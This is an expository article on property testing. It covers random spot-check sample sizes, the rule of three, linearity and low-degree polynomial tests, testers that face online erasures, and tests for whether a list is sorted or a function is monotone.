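# Property testing: what can be verified by checking a few random places

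## What a small random check can promise

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to decide whether a very large object has some property by looking at only a small part of it. The object might be a list of a billion records, a network, a probability distribution, or the function that a program computes. The procedures choose which places to check at random, and their answers are approximate in that they only distinguish objects that have the property from objects that are far from having it. Gishboliner and Shapira (2025), in *Polynomial Property Testing*, a survey of one part of the field, compare such procedures to election polling. Most of the theory concerns structure, such as whether a list is in order or whether a network splits into two groups, but the basic arithmetic already appears in a simpler case.

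### A list that should be all correct

Suppose a firm has a million paper invoices, and software has copied the total from each one into a database. Every total should be right. A clerk picks m entries at random, compares each with its invoice, and rejects the whole batch if she finds any mistake.

If a fraction ε of the entries is wrong, one random pick misses all the wrong ones with probability 1 − ε, and m independent picks all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. The clerk wants this chance to be at most some small δ:

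(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, which gives m ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the exact calculation, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, gives 298.07, so she needs 299 invoices. The shortcut on the right gives 300. If more than 1% of the entries are wrong, her chance of missing them all is even smaller.

The size of the batch appears nowhere in the formula. A list of ten thousand entries and a list of ten billion both need 299 picks. What drives the cost is the error rate that the clerk wants to rule out:

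| Share of wrong entries (ε) | Picks for δ = 1/3 | Picks for δ = 5% | Picks for δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 110 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 10,986 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the chance of error from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more picks, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many. Raskhodnikova's lecture slides, *Sublinear Algorithms*, show that 2/ε picks always suffice for the field's customary error of one third, because (1 − ε)^(2/ε) is at most e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

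The formula assumes that the clerk may pick the same invoice twice. If she never repeats a pick, she needs slightly fewer picks, and noticeably fewer on a short list. With ten wrong entries among 1,000, for example, 258 picks are enough. She must still pick at random, because checking the top 299 invoices on the pile gives no guarantee.

### The rule of three

After m clean picks, the clerk can use the same equation to find which error rates the result has ruled out. She solves (1 − U)^m = 0.05 for U, the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, U is about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three.

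In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged the rule on surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended it for groups of more than 30 patients and credited the statistician James Hanley, who had published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983. Sixty operations without a complication rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

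The bound 3/n is an upper limit, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, reports that regulatory guidance uses 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug is on the market, and that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

Current work on AI systems uses the same arithmetic. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the bound for software that reads financial documents, and arrives at the 2,995 error-free items in the table for a ceiling of 0.1%. It adds that if several such ceilings are to hold at once, the allowed 5% chance of a wrong conclusion has to be divided among them. With ten kinds of error, each gets 0.5%, and the sample for each rises from 2,995 to 5,296.

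The 5% is the chance that a batch with 1% wrong entries passes the check. It is often misread as the chance that a batch which passed has 1% wrong entries, but that depends on how many batches were bad to begin with. Suppose 900 of a supplier's 1,000 batches have 1% of their entries wrong and the other 100 are perfect. About 45 of the bad batches pass along with the 100 perfect ones, so nearly a third of the batches that pass are bad.

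In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies these odds to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. Her figure for ruling out a 1% harm rate at 5% error is again 299 prompts, fewer than the 520 in AdvBench, a standard set. How strongly a clean result counts against a 1% harm rate depends on the alternative. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 230 clean prompts if the alternative is a perfect model, but 458 if it is a model with a 0.5% harm rate.

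### Estimating a rate costs more

The clerk's check works only because she expects no errors. If she already knows that some totals are wrong and wants to know how many, that is a different task and requires many more checks.

The standard tool here is Hoeffding's inequality. It bounds the chance that the error rate in a random sample of m items differs from the true rate by ε or more:

Pr[off by at least ε] ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

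Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). An accuracy of ±1% at 95% confidence therefore requires about 18,400 items, roughly sixty times the 299. An accuracy of ±0.1% requires more than 1.8 million, compared with 2,995. Pollsters generally use a normal approximation instead, which gives 9,604 items in the worst case at ±1%. This roughly halves the sample size, but it still grows as 1/ε². The required sample is substantially smaller only when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, because samples vary less there.

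The gap arises because one wrong total is enough to reject a batch that should have none, but no single zero can show whether a long string of zeros and ones has a majority of ones. *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) uses this majority question as its first example. The test samples on the order of 1/ε² places and accepts if the share of ones exceeds (1 − ε)/2. It needs that many because chance fluctuations must be smaller than ε/2, and they shrink only with the square root of the sample size. The same method handles every property of such a string that depends only on how many ones it has.

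### Why the answer has to be approximate

A check that accepts perfect batches and rejects all others must read more than a few places. If a batch of a million totals contains one error, the clerk has about a 0.03% chance of finding it with her 299 picks. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 950,000 invoices.

For some properties, a procedure that reads only a small part of its input cannot reliably give an exact answer, however cleverly it chooses what to read. Rubinfeld and Shapira, in *Sublinear Time Algorithms*, give the example of checking whether a list is in ascending order. A procedure that skips an entry would give the same answer if that one entry were out of place. Goldreich proves a sharper version for the majority problem by comparing two strings of length n. In the first, ones fall just short of a majority, and the second changes one randomly chosen zero to a one, which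 gives ones the majority. A procedure behaves identically on both strings unless it queries the changed place, and q queries hit that place with probability at most q/n. With fewer than n/3 queries, the procedure therefore cannot be right two times out of three on both strings, even if it chooses each query based on the earlier answers.

Property testing therefore doesn't require a correct answer in borderline cases. A tester only has to distinguish objects that have the property from objects that are far from having it.

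That relaxation sometimes discards too much. Suppose the property is that a string contains an even number of ones. Deciding this exactly requires reading every bit, because flipping any one bit changes the answer. For the same reason, every string is at most one flip away from having the property, so no long string is far from it. A tester can therefore accept every long string without reading any bits, and its guarantee is correct but gives no information about whether the number of ones is even.

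Goldreich lists the situations in which the relaxed answer is good enough. Reading the whole object may be impossible. The objects that occur in practice may either have the property or be far from having it. Objects that nearly have the property may be almost as useful as those that do, or easy to repair. Or the quick check may come first, with a full inspection only for the objects that pass, which saves work only if objects far from having the property are reasonably common.

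### The definition of a tester

We represent the object as a function f on n places, where f(i) is the entry at place i. A property Π is the set of all functions that count as correct. The distance between two functions is the fraction of places at which they differ, and the distance from f to Π is the distance from f to the nearest member of Π. The function f is ε-far from Π if this distance is at least ε.

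A tester for Π is a randomised procedure that receives n and ε, looks at some places of f, and meets two conditions:

- if f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

If an object neither has the property nor is far from having it, the tester may accept or reject it. Rubinfeld and Shapira argue that this is acceptable because passing a nearly correct list does little harm, and failing it is not very unfair, since it does contain errors. A tester that must reliably accept nearly correct objects is called tolerant, and it can require far more queries.

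The probabilities refer only to the tester's own coin tosses, so the guarantee holds for every object, including one built to fool the tester, as long as the builder could not foresee the tosses. A deterministic tester lacks this protection. On the majority problem, it needs at least n/2 queries even to tell a string with a majority of ones from a string of all zeros. If it makes fewer, someone who knows where it will look can put zeros there and ones everywhere else.

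A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects an object that has the property. The clerk's check has one-sided error, and when she rejects, she can show the wrong invoice as evidence. The majority tester has two-sided error, because an unlucky sample can make it reject a string that does have a majority of ones. A one-sided tester for majority would have to read at least half the string, since seeing fewer than n/2 zeros never proves that the ones are in the minority.

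The 2/3 success probability is arbitrary, because repeating the test raises it. With a one-sided tester, a single rejection in any run is enough to reject the object, so three independent runs reduce the chance of passing a bad object from 1/3 to 1/27, or 3.7%. With two-sided error, the final verdict is the majority verdict of the runs. If each run errs with probability 1/3, it takes 23 runs for the majority to be wrong less than 5% of the time. In both cases the error falls exponentially with the number of runs, so reducing it to δ takes on the order of log(1/δ) runs. Repetition makes the verdict more reliable at the same ε, but it doesn't make the test sensitive to smaller defects.

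Testers also differ in how they access the object. A query lets the tester choose which place to check, while a sample gives it a random place. A non-adaptive tester fixes all its queries in advance, and an adaptive one can use earlier answers to choose later queries.

An example from Raskhodnikova shows what adaptive queries can do. A square black-and-white image, n pixels on a side, has the property if a straight line divides the black part from the white. The tester first queries the four corners. If all four sides of the image have ends of different colours, no straight line can separate the colours, and the tester rejects. If all corners have the same colour, the image has the property only if every pixel has that colour, and the problem reduces to the clerk's list. In the remaining case, two sides have ends of different colours. The tester runs a binary search along each of these sides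 for the place where the colour changes, and stops once it has a black and a white pixel within εn/2 of each other. If the image has the property, these pixels determine the colour everywhere outside a thin strip, which holds at most half of the errors that an ε-far image must have. The tester then checks 4/ε random pixels outside the strip. For ε = 1%, it queries 4 corners, 16 pixels for the two searches and 400 random pixels, about 420 in all, however large the image is.

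### The distance decides what the check promises

Everything above measures distance as the share of places that would have to change. The guarantee can be useless if that is the wrong measure. For example, one per cent of a firm's invoices may account for half of its money. A clerk who picks invoices uniformly at random learns about the share of invoices that are wrong, so a batch can pass even if its largest totals are wrong.

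*Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) defines testing so that the places can be drawn from any probability distribution, with distance measured by the same distribution. The clerk can therefore pick each invoice with a probability proportional to its amount. The calculation is the same as for uniform picks, but it now limits the share of money instead of the share of invoices. If 299 picks are all clean, the clerk can rule out, with 95% confidence, that invoices with wrong totals make up 1% or more of the money.

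How an object is represented matters just as much. One can describe a network with a table that has a row and a column for each member and a mark wherever two members have a link. In a network of a million people with a hundred contacts each, the marks fill 0.01% of the table. Deleting every link would change only that 0.01%, so with ε = 1% this network counts as close to an empty one. Goldreich gives an example of the opposite extreme, in which objects are stored in an error-correcting code. Any two different objects are then far apart, so the approximate question becomes the exact one again.

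### Where the idea came from

The field grew out of the question of whether a program can be trusted. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990) imagined being given a very fast program as a black box and told that it computes a certain function. They showed how to estimate, for certain functions, how often such a program is wrong on random inputs. They also showed how to get the right answer on every input from a program that is rarely wrong.

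*Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (Rubinfeld and Sudan, 1996) extended the approach to polynomials and identified why it works. Many properties amount to a rule that must hold everywhere. If a function that obeys the rule in most places must be close to one that obeys it everywhere, then checking the rule at random places is a valid test. The paper also gave the first general definition of property testing. Goldreich and colleagues developed this into a separate theory by extending it beyond algebra to graphs and allowing distributions other than the uniform one and testers that get only random samples.

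Early work dealt with functions defined only implicitly by a program, with tables of values too large to write out. A test of such a function has to use very few queries. Goldreich's *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* describes how expectations changed once people considered data stored on a disk, for which any test that reads much less than the whole data set can be useful.

### Four choices before the first pick

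Anyone running a spot-check has to choose the property, the distance, the kind of access and the allowed error, preferably before looking at anything. For the invoices, the property is that every total in the database matches the paper. The distance is the share of invoices that don't match, or the share of money on those invoices if that is what the firm cares about. Access means uniformly random picks when measuring by invoices and picks weighted by amount when measuring by money. The allowed error is a 5% chance of passing a bad batch, since the clerk never rejects a good one. With ε at 1%, the clerk needs 299 picks.

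This property is easy to check because each total is right or wrong by itself. Checking that a list is in ascending order is harder, because an entry can be out of order only relative to other entries, and the clerk would first have to work out which ones to compare.

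## Testing whether a function is linear or a low-degree polynomial

Linearity is the oldest example of a property for which it is easy to work out which entries to compare. Suppose a function f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. We add strings bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0, so 001001 + 011001 = 010000. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all strings x and y. Equivalently, there is a fixed set S of positions such that f(x) is 1 exactly when x has an odd number of ones in S. For n = 100, a full table of f would have about 10^30 entries, so nobody can check the rule for every pair.

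### The BLR test

The test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, BLR for short, checks the rule at one random pair:

1. Pick strings x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x, y and x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and otherwise reject.

A linear function always passes the test, so the error is one-sided, and whenever the test rejects, it has found three values that no linear function could produce. Two queries would not be enough. Moshkovitz and Minton (2010) point out in *Linearity Testing* that some functions are far from linear even though their values at any two points are consistent with some linear function.

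Two quite different proofs show that a function far from linear fails the test often. This needs proof because it is not obvious that a function satisfying most of the equations must be close to a single linear function.

### The majority-vote proof

Moshkovitz and Minton prove that if f is ε-far from linear, then the BLR test rejects f with probability at least min(2/9, ε/2).

If f were linear, then f(x) would equal f(y) + f(x + y) for every y. So each of the 2^n strings y gives a "vote", f(y) + f(x + y), for the value at x. The proof defines g(x) as the value with the most votes, then shows that g is close to f and, if ρ is small, linear.

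It is easy to show that f is close to g. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the votes differ from f(x), and each of those votes comes from a pair on which BLR rejects. So ρ is at least half the distance between f and g.

Now suppose ρ < 2/9. Then, for every x, more than two thirds of the votes are for g(x). To see this, fix x and let P be the share of votes for g(x), which is at least 1/2. Draw two random strings y and z. Their votes agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². They agree exactly when f(y) + f(z) = f(x + y) + f(x + z). The left side equals f(y + z) except with probability ρ, because y and z are a random pair. The right side also equals f(y + z) except with probability ρ, because x + y and x + z are a random pair whose sum is y + z. So the votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ, which is more than 5/9. Since P is at least 1/2, the inequality P² + (1 − P)² > 5/9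 implies P > 2/3.

The lopsided votes make g linear. Take any x and y and a random z. Each of these three equations fails with probability below 1/3:

- g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z)
- g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z)
- g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z)

The three failure probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one z satisfies all three equations. Adding the equations for g(x) and g(y) cancels f(z) and leaves g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). This holds for every x and y, so g is linear. Therefore, either ρ is at least 2/9 or g is linear. If g is linear, f must differ from it in at least a fraction ε of places, so ρ is at least ε/2.

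The argument requires little more than counting. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) carries it out in a deliberately weak formal theory whose basic notion is an approximate count.

The same argument works when the inputs and outputs come from other groups, and there the 2/9 is the best possible. For example, the function that takes a list of numbers modulo 9 and rounds the first to the nearest multiple of 3 is 2/3-far from linear, but BLR rejects it with probability exactly 2/9. The test rejects only when the first numbers of the two random inputs both round down or both round up. For bits, a better bound is known.

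### The Fourier proof

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues found the better bound in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* by measuring how well f matches every linear function at once. The function F(x) = (−1)^f(x) replaces the value 0 with +1 and 1 with −1. This turns addition of bits into multiplication, so BLR accepts exactly when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1.

In this notation the linear function for a set S is χ_S(x), which is +1 if x has an even number of ones in S and −1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of F at S is the average of F(x)χ_S(x) over all x:

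F̂(S) = 1 − 2 · (share of places where f differs from the linear function for S).

A coefficient of 1 means the two functions are identical, and 0 means they agree on half the inputs. The functions χ_S are orthogonal, so F is the sum of the terms F̂(S)χ_S, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

BLR accepts with probability equal to the average of (1 + F(x)F(y)F(x + y))/2. Expanding each F into its Fourier terms gives products of χ_S(x), χ_T(y) and χ_U(x + y). Since χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)χ_U(y), each average splits into a part in x, which is zero unless S = U, and a part in y, which is zero unless T = U. Only the cubes are left:

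Pr[BLR accepts] = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ F̂(S)³.

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so this bound equals the largest coefficient. The largest coefficient belongs to the closest linear function, so it equals 1 − 2 · (distance of f from linear). The acceptance probability is therefore at most 1 minus the distance, so BLR rejects with probability at least the distance.

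As a small example, let n = 3 and let f(x) be the sum of the three bits, except that f(111) is stored as 0 instead of 1. One entry in eight is wrong, so the distance is 12.5%. BLR fails on a pair when exactly one of x, y and x + y is 111. That happens for 6 pairs with x = 111, 6 with y = 111 and 6 with x + y = 111, so BLR rejects with probability 18/64, or about 28%. The formula gives the same result. The coefficient for the full set of three positions is 3/4, and the other seven are 1/4 in size, four of them positive and three negative. The cubes of all eight add up to 27/64 + 1/64 = 7/16, which makes the acceptance probability 23/32 and the rejection probability 9/32.

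That is more than twice the distance, and the example shows why. A wrong entry can turn up in any of three positions. Bellare and colleagues give the exact rejection probability for a function at distance D from a linear function ℓ as 3D − 6D² plus four times the chance that f and ℓ differ at all three queried points. They also show that BLR rejects any function at distance 1/4 or more with probability at least 45/128, about 35%, and that this figure cannot be improved. The choice of bound makes a large difference to the bill. For ε = 1% and a 5% chance of error:

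| Lower bound on the rejection probability | Value at ε = 1% | BLR tests needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/2 (majority vote) | 0.5% | 598 | 1,794 |
| ε (Fourier) | 1% | 299 | 897 |
| 3ε − 6ε² (exact formula) | 2.94% | 101 | 303 |

All three rows describe the same test with different analyses. Under the sharpest analysis, testing linearity takes 303 queries, almost the same as the clerk's 299 invoices.

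### Correcting wrong values

When the clerk's batch passes, a few totals may still be wrong, and she can't tell which. But if a function is nearly linear, she can correct its wrong values with the same voting used in the proof.

Suppose f differs from a linear function ℓ in 1% of places and someone needs ℓ(x) at a particular x. Computing f(y) + f(x + y) for a random y is safer than reading f(x), which is wrong every time if x is one of the bad places. Individually, y and x + y are uniformly random, so each has a 1% chance of being a bad place, and the sum is wrong with probability at most 2%, whatever x is. The majority of three such answers, computed with independent choices of y, is wrong at most 0.12% of the time. In the three-bit example, the stored value of f(111) is 0, but six of the eight choices of y give the correct value, 1.

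Self-correction, the method behind Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's result that a program which is rarely wrong can be made right on every input, recovers the linear function closest to f. Two different linear functions differ on exactly half of all inputs, so there is only one closest function as long as f is within distance 1/4 of a linear function. That function may not be the one the programmer intended. A program that computes the wrong linear function on every input always passes the BLR test, and self-correction returns the same wrong answers.

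The method needs each query to be uniformly random by itself, but no uniform distribution exists over the real numbers. An earlier tester by Fleming and Yoshida, described in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024), corrects the function inside a small ball around zero, where the argument nearly holds, and then scales up, since an additive function satisfies g(ax) = a·g(x) for every fraction a. That tester used on the order of log(1/ε) queries for each corrected value to make sure that all of them were right. Arora and colleagues noticed that this is unnecessary, because every corrected value is exact if f is additive, and the tester needs only one good comparison to reject if f is far from additive. Dropping the extra queries reduces the total to order 1/ε, and distance may be measured under any distribution the tester can sample from.

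### Why the queries have to be related

BLR uses x + y as its third query. A tester given the values of f only at uniformly random strings would need far more of those values when n is large.

A set of strings is independent if none of them is a sum of others in the set. Any values assigned to independent strings fit some linear function. Random strings are very likely to be independent if there are somewhat fewer than n of them. For n = 100, ninety random strings are independent with probability above 99.9%. When they are, the values of f on them have the same distribution whether f is a random linear function or pure noise. BLR, by contrast, rejects pure noise about half the time with three queries.

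Testing becomes possible once the sample goes past n, because about n random strings are enough to determine the only linear function that could match f. The tester then compares this candidate with f at fresh random places. Goldreich and Ron proved that order n + 1/ε samples are both sufficient and necessary, as Arora and colleagues report. In practice, the difference between this method and BLR may be small when n is small. At ε = 1% and a 5% chance of error, the sampling method needs about 410 samples for n = 100, while BLR needs 303 queries. For n = 10,000, the sampling method needs about 10,300 samples, while BLR still needs 303 queries.

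### Polynomials of low degree

The approach for linear functions extends to polynomials of higher degree. People have studied these tests largely because they are a component of probabilistically checkable proofs. The values now come from a finite field, a set of q numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo q when q is prime. The property is that f is a polynomial in n variables of total degree at most d. Coding theorists call the set of all such functions a Reed–Muller code.

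The tester examines f on a small, randomly placed piece of its domain, where "degree at most d" is easy to check. Over a large field, the piece can be a line. For example, along the line (1 + t, 2 + 3t), the polynomial x₁x₂ becomes 2 + 5t + 3t², which still has degree 2. A polynomial of degree d has degree at most d on every line. The tester therefore picks a random line, queries all q points on it and checks whether a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d fits the values. Any d + 1 values fit some such polynomial, so the test can reject a function only if the line has at least d + 2 points, which is also enough when q is prime.

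Over the field of two elements, a line has only two points, so the tester uses a larger set. To test whether f has degree at most d, it picks a random affine subspace of dimension d + 1, which has 2^(d+1) points, and checks that the values of f there add up to zero. This works because replacing f(x) by f(x + a) − f(x) lowers the degree by at least one, much as taking a derivative does in calculus. Doing this in d + 1 directions reduces a polynomial of degree at most d to zero, and the result expands to the sum of f over those 2^(d+1) points. For d = 1, the check is f(x) + f(x + a) + f(x + b) + f(x + a + b) = 0, which is the BLR test with a shift.

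Noga Alon and others showed that order d·4^d/ε queries suffice to test whether a function over the two-element field has degree at most d. In *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes*, Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues (2009) showed that the same test needs only order 2^d + 1/ε, which matches a known lower bound. Leaving out constant factors, this reduces the number of queries at degree 10 and ε = 1% from about a billion to about 1,100. Neither figure depends on n.

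Their proof uses induction on the number of variables instead of a majority vote. It restricts f to hyperplanes, the subspaces with one dimension fewer. If f is far from low degree on nearly all hyperplanes, the result follows by induction. If f is close to a low-degree polynomial on many hyperplanes, these polynomials can be combined into one polynomial on the whole space that is close to f.

The number of queries limits how reliably any such test can detect errors. Suppose we change a random fraction ε of a polynomial's values. A test that makes Q queries can detect this only if it queries a changed value, which happens with probability at most Qε. Minzer and Zheng (2023), in *Optimal Testing of Generalized Reed-Muller Codes in Fewer Queries*, therefore call a tester optimal if it rejects with probability of order min(1, Qε). Repeating an optimal tester about 1/(Qε) times is enough to reject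 with constant probability, using a total of order Q + 1/ε queries.

Their own result concerns fields whose size is a power of a prime, such as 256 = 2^8, where querying a whole subspace is wasteful. They proved that a sparser pattern of queries, proposed by Ron-Zewi and Sudan, is optimal. For high degrees over fields of size 2^j, this pattern needs roughly the square root of the number of queries that the full subspace requires.

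### When x + y is not a legal input

All of this assumes that the tester can query any point. Sometimes f is defined only on part of the space, such as the strings with exactly n/2 ones, which can describe networks with a fixed number of links. The sum of two such strings usually has a different number of ones, so BLR's third query often falls outside the domain.

One remedy is to draw only pairs for which x, y and x + y all have n/2 ones. Larsen, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice*, proved that this three-query test works about as well as the original. A function that passes with probability p > 1/2 agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction p of the domain, minus an error that vanishes as n grows. The best earlier result for functions that pass only slightly more often than chance needed four queries, and it guaranteed agreement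 with a linear function on only 50.2% of inputs even when the function passed 99% of the time. The standard Fourier proof fails because the domain is such a small part of the whole space that the squared coefficients no longer add up to 1. Larsen and colleagues replace f with a well-behaved function on the whole space that has nearly the same coefficients.

*Low-Degree Testing Over Boolean Slices* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that avoids the problem for polynomials of higher degree, with values that may be real numbers. The tester pairs up the n positions at random and forces the two bits in each pair to be opposite. Every such string has exactly n/2 ones, and one bit in each pair can be chosen freely, so the tester can run an ordinary low-degree test on the n/2 free bits. The number of queries grows quickly with the degree but does not depend on n.

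### When someone erases the evidence

Choosing queries also makes them predictable. In *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*, Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021) studied an adversary who can exploit this by erasing up to t values after each answer. The adversary knows the tester's program and all queries so far, but not the tester's future coin tosses. Their motivating examples were a suspect who must answer a subpoena but can still destroy related records, and people who withdraw their data once they notice an inquiry.

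BLR fails here even with t = 1. Once the tester has queried x and y, the adversary erases the value at x + y. Querying many random points first and then the sum of some pair doesn't help much. Each new point creates one new sum with each earlier point, so the adversary can erase all the new sums until the tester has made about t queries.

Kalemaj and colleagues solved this by using sums of more than two points. If f is linear, its values at any number of points add up to its value at their sum. They proved that for a random collection of any fixed even size, an ε-far function breaks this rule with probability at least ε. A reserve of m points has about 2^(m−1) subsets of even size, so a reserve somewhat larger than log₂ t has more sums than the adversary can erase. The number of queries must grow with t. If the tester makes at most log₂ t queries, the adversary can erase every sum of earlier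 queries after each step, so the tester sees only linearly independent points. For t = 1,000,000, the tester therefore needs at least 20 queries.

Larger sums are also better at finding errors. In *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023) showed that the chance of catching an ε-far function grows in proportion to the number of points in the sum, up to a constant. This reduces the total number of queries to order 1/ε + log t, which is the best possible. Arora and colleagues extended the result to nearly every t for which testing is possible by switching to purely random samples when t is very large. They also showed that no tester works if the adversary can erase more than 20ε² of the table per query, which is 0.2% at ε = 1%.

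Tests for higher-degree polynomials are harder to protect because they query more structured sets of points. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that over the two-element field, a tester for degree d ≥ 2 needs on the order of (log t)^d queries. Minzer and Zheng's *Adversarial Low Degree Testing* (2023) gave the first testers for all degrees and fields in this model, but these testers needed about (log t)^(3d) queries over prime fields.

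Kelman, Meir and Zheng closed most of this gap in *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary* (May 2026) by combining structure with random sampling. Their tester picks a random subspace U of dimension r, queries f at random points of U, and accepts if some polynomial of degree at most d fits all the answers. It also accepts if it encounters an erased value, so it never rejects a polynomial of degree at most d. Setting r = n would give uniform sampling, while setting r = 2 over the two-element field gives a U consisting of 0, x, y and x + y, the points of BLR. The best r is between these two, at about log_q t plus a multiple of d.

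A subspace of this size is small enough to sample easily, because within U the function has only r variables instead of n. It is also too large for the adversary to erase much of it. After Q queries the adversary has erased at most tQ points, so the chance that the tester ever queries an erased point is at most tQ²/q^r. With 1,000 erasures per query, 500 queries and 40 dimensions over the two-element field, that chance is about 0.02%, even if the adversary knows which subspace the tester is using.

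For a fixed ε and a fixed field, the tester needs on the order of (log t / d)^d queries, with a constant inside the parentheses that depends on the field. For degrees up to q, the lower bound is (log_q t / d)^d, which settles how the number of queries grows with t. The constants are large, however. Even for degree 1 over the two-element field, the theorem requires a subspace of at least 158 dimensions and more than 22,000 queries in a single run, and it guarantees rejection with probability only 1/128. Anyone who had to test linearity against an adversary would do better to use the sums of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues.

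Linearity can be tested despite erasures because a function far from linear breaks the rule in very many ways, and each point is involved in many of them. By contrast, Kalemaj and colleagues constructed lists that are far from sorted although each entry is out of order with only one other entry. When the tester reads one of the two, the adversary erases the other, so no number of queries suffices even at one erasure per query. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that sortedness can be tested if the adversary gets fewer erasures than the tester gets queries. If the adversary can save up erasures, testing is possible at a rate of about ε erasures per query.

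## Testing order, monotonicity and dependence on few variables

A list is in ascending order if no entry is larger than a later one. The obvious spot-check, comparing random pairs of neighbours, can miss a list that is badly out of order. Suppose someone swaps the two halves of a list of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, so that it runs from 500,001 to 1,000,000 and then from 1 to 500,000. Half of the entries would have to change to put the list in order, yet only one pair of neighbours is out of order. Each comparison has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

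Comparing two random entries from anywhere in the list detects the swapped halves about half the time. But that check fails on the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, where each entry is out of order only with its partner. Half of these entries would also have to change to put the list in order, yet a random pair consists of partners only about once in a million tries. *Sublinear Algorithms Lecture 2* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) uses small versions of both lists to show why neither check works.

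The clerk could also read m random entries and compare all of the roughly m²/2 pairs. She would need about 2,450 entries to catch the second list with 95% probability, and about 17,300 if only 10,000 pairs of neighbours were swapped. These numbers grow with the square root of the list's length. According to Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms Lecture 6*, no tester that sees only uniformly random entries can avoid this growth.

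### Checking a list by binary search

Ergün, Kannan and others found a much cheaper test in 1998. It compares a random entry with others at every distance, from half the list away to right next door. One round goes like this:

1. Pick a random position s and query its entry.
2. Query the middle entry of the list, then the middle entry of the half that contains s, and keep halving until only s is left.
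3. Reject if any of these middle entries is out of order with the entry at s.

A sorted list passes every round. Call a position good if a round that picks it finds nothing wrong. Take two good positions, i and j, with i before j. The searches for them use the same midpoints until they split at some midpoint k, which lies between i and j or is one of them. Both searches compared their entry with the one at k and found nothing wrong, so the entry at i is at most the entry at k, which is at most the entry at j. The good entries are therefore in order, so changing only the other entries would sort the list. If the list is ε-far from sorted, at least a fraction ε of the positions are not good, so each round rejects with probability at least ε.

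For ε = 1% and a 5% chance of error, the test again needs 299 rounds. Each round on a list of a million entries reads at most 20 of them. Since the rounds share their first few midpoints, the whole test reads at most 3,800 different entries. For a billion entries, the limit is 6,790. The two lists above are easy cases because each fails half of all rounds. In the list with swapped neighbours, the search for one entry in each swapped pair always passes through the other.

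The test makes on the order of (log n)/ε queries. Raskhodnikova reports that the best possible number is of order log(εn)/ε, so the logarithm is unavoidable for a fixed ε.

The proof uses only the fact that order carries over from the pairs i, k and k, j to the pair i, j. Some other rules carry over in the same way, such as a limit on how fast a sensor reading may change. If two readings each respect the limit relative to a reading taken between them, they respect it relative to each other. Any rule of this kind has a test that reads the same number of entries, as long as every partial list that obeys the rule can be completed without breaking it.

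The fixed midpoints are a weakness if some entries are missing before the test begins. According to Raskhodnikova's 2020 account, a single missing entry was enough to break every optimal sortedness tester then known. She and three co-authors had solved this by choosing each split point at random from the remaining entries. If a fraction α of the list is missing, the number of queries grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α), so it doubles when half the list is missing.

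### Functions that should never fall

The same question arises for rules with many inputs. A lending rule, for example, might have n yes-or-no inputs, each phrased so that "yes" favours the applicant. Changing an answer from no to yes should then never turn an approval into a refusal. Such a rule is a function f that takes n bits and returns one bit, and f is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes the output from 1 to 0.

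Two strings that differ in one bit form an edge, and an edge is violated if the function's output decreases when that bit changes from 0 to 1. The edge tester picks random edges and rejects if it finds a violated one. The number of edges it needs to check depends on how many violated edges a function must have if it is ε-far from monotone.

The answer comes from a procedure that repairs f one variable at a time. For each variable in turn, it swaps the two outputs on every violated edge in that direction. Repairing one variable never increases the number of violated edges in another variable's direction. This can be checked by going through the possible outputs on four strings that differ only in those two variables. After the last variable, no violated edge is left. Each swap changes two outputs, so if f had V violated edges at the start, the procedure changes at most 2V outputs.

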